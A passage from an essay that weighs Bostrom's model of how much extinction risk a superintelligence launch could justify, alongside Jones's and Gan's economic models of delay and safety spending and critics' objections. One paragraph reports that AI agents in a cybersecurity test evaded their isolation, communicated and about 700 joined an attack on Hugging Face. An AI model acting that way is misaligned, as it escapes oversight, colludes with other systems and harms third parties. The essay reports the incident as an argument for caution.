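Discounting makes such a difference because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. At a 3 per cent discount rate, a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a year of life today.

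The returns in Bostrom's curve probably diminish too slowly. A person who followed the curve would accept up to a 40 per cent chance of dying immediately in return for doubling the rest of her life. Bostrom says few people would accept such a gamble at 50 per cent, and probably few would at 40. If people are more cautious than the curve implies, the limits in that row should be lower.

### What the 97 per cent means

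Even if every assumption were right, the 97 per cent would only be the risk at which launching now is no better than never launching. At a risk of 96 per cent, life expectancy after a launch is 56 years, compared with 40 without one. But that 56 is an average of a 24-in-25 chance that everyone dies at once and a 1-in-25 chance that people live for many centuries.

Safety is also still worth pursuing when the acceptable risk is high. If a successful launch would bring 1,400 years, lowering the risk from 20 per cent to 19 adds 14 years to everyone's life expectancy. Hardly any public health programme has achieved as much. Someone who accepts all of Bostrom's reasoning should therefore want a lot of mitigation, provided it doesn't take too long. Most of his paper is about how long people should wait for it, which is a separate calculation.

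Bostrom deliberately sets aside future generations and what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether digital minds have moral status or whether people are living in a simulation. He also treats death as the only bad outcome. Because the quality weights are positive, the formula cannot represent a world in which a superintelligence, or the people who control it, kept others alive in misery. A real chance of such a world would lower the limit on acceptable extinction risk, and could make a launch unwise even when that risk is quite low.

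One omission could instead justify taking more risk. The x in the formula is the chance that everyone dies, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave some people alive. Bostrom notes that the tolerable chance of building such a system could therefore be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction.

He says that the analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy. Nobody controls the date of a launch, and trying to change it could have effects that the models ignore. But he takes the models as evidence that people who want to live longer should not dismiss a launch just because it is very risky.

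### When the benefit is wealth

How much risk AI's benefits could justify depends heavily on whether people want it to make them rich or to keep them alive. In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks when people should continue AI's rapid progress and when they should stop. His answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

In the working paper that preceded the article, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, a number he admits is made up. People choose how many years to use the AI, then stop and keep the wealth they have gained.

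Using the AI for one more year raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. This is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. For a typical American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio is roughly six. Americans should therefore start using the AI. As they get richer, each additional dollar matters less to them, and a year of life becomes worth more relative to a year's consumption. They should stop when the ratio reaches ten.

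How soon they reach that point depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

| γ | Years of use | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

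The tolerable risk falls so steeply because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. In Jones's example with γ at 2, an American's present life is worth 6 on a scale where death is 0, and a life of infinite wealth would be worth only 7. Risking death for infinite wealth is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of survival multiplied by 7 is more than 6, so nobody should accept a risk above about 14 per cent. When γ is 1 there is no ceiling, and enough wealth can make up for almost any risk.

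The ceiling is plausible. In slides about this work, Jones (2025) remarks that people do not need a fourth flat-screen television. He also gives similar results for a single gamble, with a tolerable risk of 33 per cent when γ is 1 and at most 2 per cent when γ is 2 or 3. He wonders whether entrepreneurs are not very risk averse, which would help explain why some seem happy to take a gamble that most people would refuse.

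The 33 per cent figure is unreliable, because a small change in the assumptions reduces it to zero. If each year of use carried a 2 per cent risk instead of 1, people should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption. For Americans it is already worth about six times, so at that risk they should not use the AI at all, whichever of these values γ takes.

Jones points out that people on low incomes would be more willing to risk their lives for higher living standards. That could be reasonable, since a family that can barely afford food would gain far more from growth than one that already has most of what it wants. The people who decide how fast to develop AI are mostly rich, so by their own interests they should be among the most cautious, unless they hope for something other than money.

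### When the benefit is longer life

Jones's results favor caution except when AI could lengthen people's lives. He explains that gains in life expectancy are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. If an AI saves people from dying of cancer but might also kill them, they can compare the two chances of death directly, and it doesn't matter that buying more things would bring them little pleasure. Being rich strengthens the case for accepting the risk, because rich people have more to enjoy in each additional year.

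Jones finds that if AI could halve death rates, people would accept a risk of about 25 per cent, even with γ at 3. Without that benefit, they would accept 2 per cent or less. Bostrom's simplest formula gives 50 per cent for the same improvement, because halving the yearly chance of dying doubles life expectancy. The two models differ in many ways, but in both, cures are the main reason to accept a large risk. Anyone who argues that AI's benefits justify a risk of extinction should therefore explain why AI would bring cures and why safer tools couldn't bring most of them.

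Like *Astronomical Waste*, Jones's model includes future people, because it assumes that the population continues forever if it survives. The size of the population and the value of the long future cancel out, since a larger future makes both extinction worse and growth better. But Jones's advice is very different from Bostrom's in 2003, because nobody in his model can get the same growth later at a lower risk. If they could, someone who counts future people would have a strong reason to wait, since the benefits would be lost only for the length of the delay, whereas extinction would be permanent.

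### How much to spend on lowering the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, works out how much of their income people should spend on making AI safer if they are going to build it anyway. He begins with Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3 per cent of people who caught it. In response, Americans cut back their economic activity and lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP. Many experts believe that AI poses at least as great a risk over the next decade.

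American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger is spread over twenty years, spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year could be justified, but only if the spending averts the danger.

Jones uses the following formula to take account of how well it works. If s is the share of income that people spend on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

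s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Remaining life is worth about 180 times a year's consumption. With a risk of 1 per cent and an effectiveness of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

Jones's main estimate is much higher. He assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years, and that spending could eliminate at most half of that risk. He also assumes that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. On these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year. If the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, the figure falls to 8.3 per cent. Jones then varies the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life at random within wide limits, and finds that the best amount averages more than 8 per cent of GDP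 a year. In most cases, spending at least 1 per cent is worthwhile even if people place no value on future generations.

One per cent of American GDP is close to $300 billion a year, whereas Shulman and Thornley allowed at most $10 billion for AI over a decade. Jones's figure is so much larger partly because he assumes that very large sums would still buy a good deal of safety. Nobody knows whether they would. AI safety is a small field, and there might not be enough capable researchers to use $300 billion well. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones himself doesn't claim to know exactly what the right number is.

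The general conclusion is more secure than the percentages. When Jones finds that people should spend nothing, the risk is typically low and the available measures are ineffective, so a sceptic has to believe something close to both. Jones's calculation, like Shulman and Thornley's, values only the lives of people already alive. Someone with the protection view could accept it as it stands, while someone with the benefit-based view would add the value of the future that the spending protects.

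### What people actually want

Critics of Bostrom's 2026 paper have mostly objected to what he counts rather than to his arithmetic. Häggström imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He doubts that she would accept even 1 per cent, and thinks she would be more likely to dismiss the question as crazy. He argues that defending the model by saying she is confused about her own interests would be a kind of paternalism, with everybody's life at stake.

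People also want things that a count of healthy years leaves out. They want their children to grow up and the world to carry on after them, and many want to live in a world they can still understand. Some don't want to live for many centuries, for religious or other reasons.

Bostrom has accepted that people have such wishes, and his paper deals with some of them. An old woman might prefer a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who are young enough to wait. Her grandchildren might prefer an earlier one for her sake. Bostrom thinks these concerns may roughly cancel out. This is plausible for a choice between launching a few years earlier or later. It is much less plausible for the risk of extinction, because many people want humanity to continue and hardly anyone wants it to end.

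A simple change to the formula shows how much this wish could matter. Suppose a man cares about humanity's survival as much as 40 more years of his own life, and humanity is sure to survive if nobody launches superintelligence. Never launching is then worth 80 years to him instead of 40. A successful launch is worth 1,440 years if it would give him another 1,400 years of life, or 100 if it would give him only another 60. The highest risk he should accept falls from 97 per cent to 94 in the first case, and from 33 per cent to 20 in the second. If he valued humanity's survival at 1,000 years of his own life, the 97 per cent would fall to about 57. Many parents would die for their children, so such a strong preference isn't absurd, but nobody has measured how common it is.

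The evidence about what old people want is better. In a study that Bostrom cites, researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up to have excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most, and the relatives and others who spoke for them tended to underestimate how much they wanted to live. This is a good reason not to assume that people have had enough of life by 80. But the patients were deciding about their own time, so we can't infer from their answers how much risk they would impose on their grandchildren to live longer.

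### Leaving out future generations

A more basic complaint is that Bostrom settled the answer by counting only existing people. If nothing matters except how long they live, and only superintelligence can greatly lengthen their lives, they should obviously accept a large risk to get it. On the same assumptions, nothing would be wrong with humanity dying out peacefully because people stopped having children, an outcome many people find troubling.

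Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting himself up for a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying would follow if only existing people counted. He adds that Bostrom must take responsibility for choosing which of the two standards to study now and which to leave for later.

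Bostrom has replied that he doesn't think the person-affecting standard is all of ethics. It could be one part of a more complicated view, or one party in a "moral parliament", where several theories have votes in proportion to how plausible they are. He thinks it is useful to work out what each theory implies before combining them, and notes that his earlier papers did this for the impersonal standard. He also argues that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing the interests of everyone who might ever live. They spend far more on services for people alive today than on storing nuclear waste safely for their descendants.

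It is reasonable to study one moral theory at a time, and philosophers often do. Counting the interests of eight billion people equally isn't selfish, though some of his critics have implied it is. But the comparison with governments supports his argument less than he needs it to. A government that spends little on people in the distant future cares less about them than about its own voters, but it still cares whether they ever exist. Most politicians would be alarmed to learn that everyone had become infertile, even if nobody alive would suffer from it.

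The paper's wording is also bolder than his replies. Its title refers to "existing people", and he states the restriction clearly near the beginning. But its abstract opens with the claim that developing superintelligence "is not like playing Russian roulette", without adding that this is true only if future generations don't count. For someone who counts them, the comparisons to roulette and surgery are both poor. A patient who dies in surgery doesn't prevent other people from having descendants.

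### Who would get the extra years

Averages can hide large differences in who benefits. Suppose that after a successful launch only one person in ten could get the new treatments, and the rest lived for another 40 years as before. Average remaining life would be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40, or 176 years, and launching would raise the average at any risk below 77 per cent. But nine people in ten would gain nothing, so in their own interest they should not accept any risk.

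Bostrom's definition of the risk leads to a similar problem. He notes that x can also stand for the expected share of people who die when superintelligence arrives. The formula then treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 per cent of people, with the rest living for another 1,400 years. Critics find it monstrous to accept those certain deaths in exchange for the survivors' long lives. They argue that accepting a 97 per cent chance of extinction is even worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

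He has answered that the model was only meant to show when life expectancy rises, and that it would be highly misleading to read it as saying that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. By design, it leaves out how gains and losses are distributed. He also thinks there may be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing a dangerous technology to go ahead, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. Even a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance produces very unequal results.

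The first answer is correct, although it means that no one can use the simple model to decide what to do. The other answer is weaker, because people who launch superintelligence knowing that it will probably kill everyone are doing more than allowing progress to continue. If the launch goes wrong, it would be natural to say that they killed the victims.

Bostrom thinks concern for inequality may even favour speed. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a launch of superintelligence and less time to wait for it, and many people believe policy should give extra weight to those who are worst off. His argument about the old also holds if the benefits are modest. If superintelligence added 20 years to everyone's life, a person with five years left should accept up to an 80 per cent risk of death for herself, while a child with 70 years left should accept only up to about 22 per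 cent.

Bostrom's argument about the poor also depends on their actually receiving the benefits. Many people in poor countries still can't get medicines that have been cheap elsewhere for decades. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country and the people who build the technology might gain more than others, but he places this outside the scope of his paper. Who benefits matters a great deal to his argument, because a poor family that would share the risk but not the treatments has good reason to oppose an early launch.

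### Other ways to live longer

Treating the choice as now or never also means assuming that people will keep dying at today's rates if nobody builds superintelligence. If ordinary medicine or more limited AI could add decades to people's lives, people would give up less by forgoing superintelligence. If such a treatment raised remaining life from 40 years to 60, the tolerable risk would fall from 33 per cent to zero in the modest case, but only from 97 per cent to about 96 in the 1,400-year case.

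Bostrom agrees that better medicine would be a reason to launch later, but he doesn't estimate how likely such medical progress is. Critics find this omission strange in a paper that examines the progress of safety research in such detail. He has replied that research on ageing has advanced slowly so far. He has also considered cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. He thinks current methods have some chance of preserving people well enough, but hardly anybody signs up. Perhaps people find cryonics distasteful or doubt that it works, but the low uptake may also be evidence that most people want a very long life less than Bostrom assumes.

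### The danger of a memorable number

Häggström's greatest fear is that policymakers will use the paper. He worries that it will encourage Dario Amodei, whom he regards as intelligent enough to see its faults but also highly motivated to press ahead. Amodei's later call for pacing makes the worry about him look less pressing, but an official or investor could still use the "97 per cent" figure to justify a decision already made.

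Häggström had a similar worry in 2016 about an earlier calculation of Bostrom's, which favoured extreme caution instead of risk. Using the impersonal standard, Bostrom had calculated that reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. Häggström felt "extremely uneasy" that politicians might take this literally. He was right to be uneasy about both calculations. A government that acted on the earlier one could let millions of people die for an immeasurably small gain in safety, and acting on the later one could mean launching a system that would almost certainly kill everyone.

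Bostrom says plainly that his models don't settle policy, and he can hardly be blamed for every careless reader. But a minister who remembers only the 97 per cent figure won't know that it assumes another 1,400 years of life for everybody. If the treatments added just 20 years and she discounted the future at 3 per cent, by the same reasoning she should refuse any risk above 15 per cent, even before considering her grandchildren.

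## What a delay buys and what it costs

The 97 per cent figure compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, and few people want either. Most people who hope for AI's benefits disagree about how long to wait for them. A heart patient who has decided to have an operation may still put it off for six months if a better surgeon is about to join the hospital. Whether she should depends on how much better the surgeon is and how likely she is to die while waiting.

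### When waiting stops paying

Bostrom models this choice. He keeps the hazards m₀ and m₁ from his simpler model, but in this one the chance P that a launch kills everyone falls at a steady rate k while the developers wait and safety research continues.

Suppose the developers wait a little longer, for d years, where d is small. This has three effects on the average person's life expectancy:

1. People live d more years in the world as it is now.
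2. The risk falls by k × P × d. Since a successful launch gives each person 1/m₁ years, this adds k × P × d/m₁ years.
3. A fraction m₀ × d of people die during the wait. Each of them loses a 1 − P chance of 1/m₁ years, which takes away m₀ × d × (1 − P)/m₁ years.

Waiting pays if the gains exceed the loss. Dividing everything by d gives

1 + kP/m₁ > m₀(1 − P)/m₁

and multiplying by m₁ and collecting the terms in P gives

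P > (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

So someone who cares only about the benefits should want to wait until the risk falls to this level, because until then safety research adds more to people's expected future than disease and old age take away.

With Bostrom's figures, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400, so the numerator is about 0.024. The table starts from a risk of 50 per cent.

| Yearly fall in the risk | k | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Best wait |
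|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 69% | None |
| 10% | 0.105 | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 0.693 | 3.4% | 3.9 years |

These waits agree with the ones Bostrom published. (One of his other entries looks like a slip. For a starting risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, he has 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.)

The best wait is longest when safety research progresses fairly slowly. If the risk halves every year, most of it is gone after four years. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, waiting ten years would lower it from 50 per cent to about 45, and in the model more than a fifth of the people alive today would die in the meantime. If it falls by 10 per cent a year, about a fifth of them also die before the launch, but waiting still raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910.

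### How far to trust the waiting times

The advice to launch immediately when progress is slow depends heavily on treating all years equally. If people discount future years at 3 per cent, so that distant centuries count for little, the best wait in the 1 per cent case rises from zero to 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, the best wait falls back to zero. The best wait changes less in the other two cases. With a 10 per cent yearly fall, for example, it stays between about 7 and 11 years.

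Bostrom's figure for m₀ also overstates the harm of short delays. He uses 1/40 because people have about 40 years left on average, but a constant hazard of 1/40 means that 2.5 per cent of people die every year. For eight billion people that would be 200 million deaths. The actual number, at his own figure of 170,000 a day, is about 62 million, or 0.8 per cent. Most people alive now will die decades from now, so far fewer would die during a delay of a few years than the model assumes. With m₀ at 0.8 per cent, waiting in the 10 per cent case would be worthwhile until the risk had fallen to about 6 per cent, which would take nearly 20 years. On his other assumptions, the right delay is between 9 and 20 years, since the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age.

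Other critics object to how much risk remains at the end of the wait. In *The go/no-go model is not meant to show...*, an online exchange about the paper, one critic considers a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 5 per cent a year. Under the model, the best time to launch comes when the risk is still 32 per cent. The critic compares finding this date to working out the best time "to enact horror".

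The remaining risk is so high because the model balances the end of humanity against ordinary deaths, with no extra weight for humanity's survival. Bostrom credits Binder with an earlier, simpler model from 2021 that can include that weight. Binder compares the background danger of going without superintelligence with the one-off danger of launching it. The best time to launch is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch equals the yearly background danger. In symbols, kP/(1 − P) = m, or P = m/(m + k), which is Bostrom's formula with m₁ set to zero.

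If m is the chance that humanity dies out in a given year, it is far smaller than any one person's chance of dying that year. Suppose it is 0.1 per cent, and the risk of a launch again starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. People should then wait about 38 years, until the risk is just under 1 per cent. But a government that expected to lose a war within a few years might set m to its own chance of destruction. It would then launch sooner, accepting a much greater risk than the rest of humanity should.

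### Moving fast, then pausing

In the models so far, safety research progresses at the same rate every year. Bostrom doubts this, because researchers can't test a system that doesn't exist yet. Once they have a system capable enough to launch, they can probe it for faults and use it to help with the research. He expects a "safety windfall" at that point, followed by diminishing returns as they solve the easier problems.

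In one of his scenarios, developers need five years to build the system, and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year while they build it. It then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, by 25 per cent over the next year, and slowly after that. If the risk is 50 per cent at the start, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after the system is ready. By then the risk has fallen to about 20 per cent, and further research would reduce it too little to justify the deaths that would occur during a longer pause.

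Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the developers could have the system at once, they should skip the five years of preparation but still pause for 1.3 years before launching. They would launch five years earlier, with a risk of about 26 per cent instead of 20.

He adds that people should adjust the length of the pause as safety test results come in, launching sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In the five-year scenario, when nobody knows how dangerous the system is, adding tests lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the risk at launch from about 20 per cent to 17. In another scenario, good test results shorten the average pause by two years. The tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

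Engineers usually learn more from a real machine than from a drawing of one, so some windfall is likely. But Bostrom made up its size, and the advice to hurry depends on that number. The advice also assumes that a powerful system is fairly safe while its makers are studying it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test at the time. La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them, which were supposed to work in isolation, found a way to communicate, and that about 700 joined the attack. If a system can do damage during testing, a pause before deployment comes too late to prevent it.

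### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom warns that a badly planned pause could be worse than no pause. One that comes too early may look pointless, leaving people less willing to pause when it would help. Regulators might produce "safety theater", which slows down useful products without making anything safer. If the rules exempt national security, research may move from companies to the military, where fewer outsiders can see it. Research could also move to countries that care less about safety, and a government strong enough to prevent this everywhere might become oppressive.

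A temporary pause could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The people in charge might prefer each day to launch a little later, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. This could happen even if nobody procrastinates, because the decision may always belong to healthy middle-aged people who can wait decades. When they grow old, a younger group with the same interests will have replaced them.

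These dangers depend on who pauses. Bostrom most favours a pause in which a leading company uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new government powers, and it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but it is more likely to bring bureaucracy and military exemptions. An international ban could close off those exemptions, but it would leave nowhere for development to continue if the ban lasted longer than needed.

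Most of his warnings describe things that might happen, and he doesn't say how likely they are. Some are also unlikely to come true together, because a pause that some people evade is unlikely to become a permanent worldwide ban, and one that everyone obeys won't drive research underground. The warnings are better read as advice on how to design a pause than as a reason never to have one.

### Amodei's extra year or two

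Amodei also thinks a delay is more useful late than early. In his view, slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say how they would use the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. Trying to solve their alignment problems, he writes, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. According to La Tercera, he would use the time to work on alignment, understanding what happens inside models, safety tests and companies' internal procedures.

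In Bostrom's model, Amodei thinks k was close to zero in 2023 and is now large. He is probably right that it has grown. But extra time has uses besides laboratory research. Infobae reports that his plan for companies to agree on limits requires the American government to exempt them from antitrust law. Lawyers and officials could have started work on that exemption in 2023 without a capable model to study. His reasoning could also justify putting off a slowdown indefinitely, since the models of 2028 may be far more advanced than today's.

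Amodei's plan is criticized both by people more worried than he is and by people less worried. Mowshowitz, who is more worried, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei simply asserts that good practice and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a year or two of the same kind of work won't be enough, and people who want the benefits will need to wait much longer for better methods.

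Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes the opposite complaint. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his reaction to Amodei's November essay, which asks Congress for a speed limit. Le Pogam says that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects that regulating companies with many lawyers would let those companies write the rules and keep newcomers out.

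Le Pogam's objection would apply even if safety research were making excellent progress, because it concerns who controls the delay. It is a good reason to give officials narrow powers. Amodei's proposal is fairly narrow in that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. But a government agency could extend the wait, and Le Pogam could reasonably ask who would stop it from doing so repeatedly.

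### A cap on risk and a limit on delay

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks under what conditions a regulator could promise both safety and speed. The safety promise is a ceiling on the monthly chance of catastrophe, meaning that people irreversibly lose control of AI. The speed promise is a deadline for each stage of development, which may arrive no more than a set number of months late because a longer delay could let a rival take the lead.

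Gan compares six ways of pacing a company, building on four that the AI Futures Project proposed. Each changes how the company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research to make models more powerful.

| Option | What the company must do | What inspectors must check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for customers | Stop all research for some months and use its chips to serve customers | That nobody is training or improving models |
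| Pause for safety | Stop capability research and give its chips to safety research | That those chips really do safety research |
| Computing floors | Keep, for example, 70% of computing for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company classifies its work |
| Safety floor | Move some computing from customers to safety and leave capability research alone | How the company classifies its work |
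| Lag | Use only older models to do AI research, for example those at least nine months old | Which models the researchers use |
| Risk ceiling | Slow down whenever the monthly risk would pass a cap, for example 1% | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

Amodei's 60 to 90 days would be a short version of the lag. A ceiling on risk differs from the other options because it fixes the risk and lets the length of the delay vary. If a regulator instead fixes how a company divides its computing, everyone knows roughly when the next model will arrive but not how dangerous it will be.

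In Gan's model, danger comes both from having a powerful AI in the world and from each advance to a stronger one. A slower pace spreads the same advances over more months, so it adds to the first danger and leaves the second unchanged. A delay is therefore harmful unless researchers use the extra time to make AI safer.

The main scenario covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, with three quarters of that risk in the last three months. Gan sets the ceiling at about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies and allows at most 12 months of delay.

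Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if a company devotes all its computing to the work, for a total of at least 17 months. The 30 months available are enough only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. Below that level, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

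One policy that can keep them is for the company to do only safety research for a year, then build the same series of models, each a year later than it would have at full speed. Because computing power doubles every six months, capability research that would have needed half of the company's computing needs only an eighth after the delay, and the rest can go to safety.

This policy works if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 8 per cent, against 75 per cent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. The loss comes early, since they get no service for the first 30 months. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, a company could keep both promises with seven and a half months of safety work at the start, and customers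 would lose only about 4 per cent.

A fall from 75 per cent to 8 would far outweigh what such a delay gives up, but these numbers rest on judgement rather than measurement. The 75 per cent, the 18 months and the year of permitted delay come from the AI Futures Project. Gan works out the productivity of safety research from the project's belief that strict safety rules would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 40, and says that nobody has measured this productivity. The 75 per cent is also much higher than most estimates. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10 per cent.

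The productivity figure is optimistic too. It implies that an ordinary amount of safety research removes 8.3 per cent of the remaining danger every month, or about 64 per cent a year. If that were true, Bostrom's formula would also favour a delay. With an initial 75 per cent chance that everyone dies, people who cared only about their own life expectancy would do best to wait more than three years.

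Gan and Bostrom disagree about when to pause. In Gan's main scenario, the best time for a year-long pause is at the start, when the models are still fairly harmless and all the dangerous advances lie ahead. Pausing near the end makes things worse, because the company would already have a very dangerous system. Starting at once would still be best even if safety research became three times as productive over time. A later start is clearly better only if half of the early findings also stop applying to stronger models, and then it lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30 per cent to 27. Bostrom gets a different answer largely because he assumes that the system endangers nobody until its launch. After the attack on Hugging Face, Gan's assumption that a system can be dangerous before launch looks more realistic.

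### What a rival does to the value of waiting

All these calculations change if a rival is building the same technology. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, which justifies a nine-year wait. If the rival will launch in one year regardless, the leader can reduce the risk only to 45 per cent before then. That year of waiting adds about 50 years to life expectancy, a quarter of what the full nine years would have added. After that, the leader's caution protects people only if the rival is cautious too.

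A delay is therefore useful for about as long as the rival needs to catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. This is why he can call a six-week delay at his own company "very substantial". A single company can wait for weeks or perhaps months before rivals catch up, while a country whose companies all slow down together may have up to a year.

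Small differences in the lead matter a great deal. If the rival needed six months to catch up instead of twelve, safety research in Gan's scenario would have to be at least 72 per cent as productive as assumed, rather than 57 per cent. Alberto thinks China is so far behind that America could pace development without losing its lead. If so, there would be more time. If an American slowdown also slowed Chinese companies, the useful delay would be longer still.

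Amodei wants to slow down while widening the lead through chip controls and better security. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* finds a tension between these aims and describes a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its outcomes, both players would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. In another, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. Taking away the follower's chips doesn't end this second situation, which ends only when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought. Amodei gives one sentence to sharing evidence of danger with Beijing, and on this reasoning he should put more effort into it. Chip controls can still help, because a follower that wants to sprint but can't gives the leader more time. But they may also make China less willing to agree to anything.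 Alberto reports that Xi Jinping dismissed the call for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook".

Even if two countries both wanted to wait, each would need to check that the other was waiting. Amodei compares his speed limit on AI that improves itself to the SALT treaties, which limited nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground explosions because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance.

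Evaluators inside the companies could see much more than a satellite can, but China would have to admit them too. Bostrom suggests a simpler agreement for a close race, in which both countries suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors confirm that the biggest data centres are idle. This would probably delay development by months instead of years, but inspectors can recognize an idle data centre much more easily than one that is improving models slowly.

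## Whether a stake in the benefits weakens safety decisions

A pause in AI development that ends when the tests look good has a weakness if the people who interpret the tests want to go ahead, because that wish can bias their judgment even if they are honest. Similarly, a surgeon who earns a fee for each operation may be honest and still find that most of his patients need surgery soon. A heart patient deciding when to have her operation would want to know about that fee.

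Critics of the AI companies think a stake in the benefits is already weakening safety decisions. They say that people who want the benefits, or who profit from them, will always find reasons to judge the risk acceptable. Häggström accuses Dario Amodei of this, and suspects he is driven more by glory and ambition than by money.

Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. The person honestly believes he has weighed the evidence fairly. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes an experiment in which pairs of people read the file of a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and tried to agree on a settlement, one playing the injured man and the other the driver he was suing. Of the pairs who learned their roles before reading the file, 28 per cent failed to agree, compared with 6 per cent of those who learned them afterwards. Knowing their side while they read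 had apparently changed what people thought was fair.

The charge is stronger against someone who profits than against someone who wants cures. A disaster would destroy the cures too, so someone who wants them has a strong reason to find out how large the risk is. A company's owners keep much of the profit if it wins the race, but most of the victims of a disaster it caused would be other people. The owners could therefore take too much risk without any error in their reasoning. The desire for glory creates a similar incentive, since only the first person to cure a disease gets the credit.

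The opposite charge, which accelerationists make against drug regulators, is that people who answer only for harm will block benefits nobody sees. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors and electricity became more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimate in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) that people then used less heating in cold weather, and that more people died as a result than died because of the accident. Nobody can identify which deaths the higher prices caused, so no official had to answer for them.

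### When Congress changed what regulators are for

A dual mandate requires one body both to promote a technology and to keep it safe. The United States Congress has twice acted against dual mandates, but in 2024 it moved somewhat toward them.

| Change | Wording before | Wording after |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1974 | To encourage "widespread participation in the development and utilization of atomic energy for peaceful purposes", consistent with public safety | Licensing and regulation "separated from the performance of the other functions of the Commission" |
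| Federal Aviation Administration, 1996 | To regulate air commerce so as to "best promote its development and safety" | To treat safety and security "as the highest priorities in air commerce" |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2024 law | To provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety" | To protect the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technologies, "for the benefit of society" |

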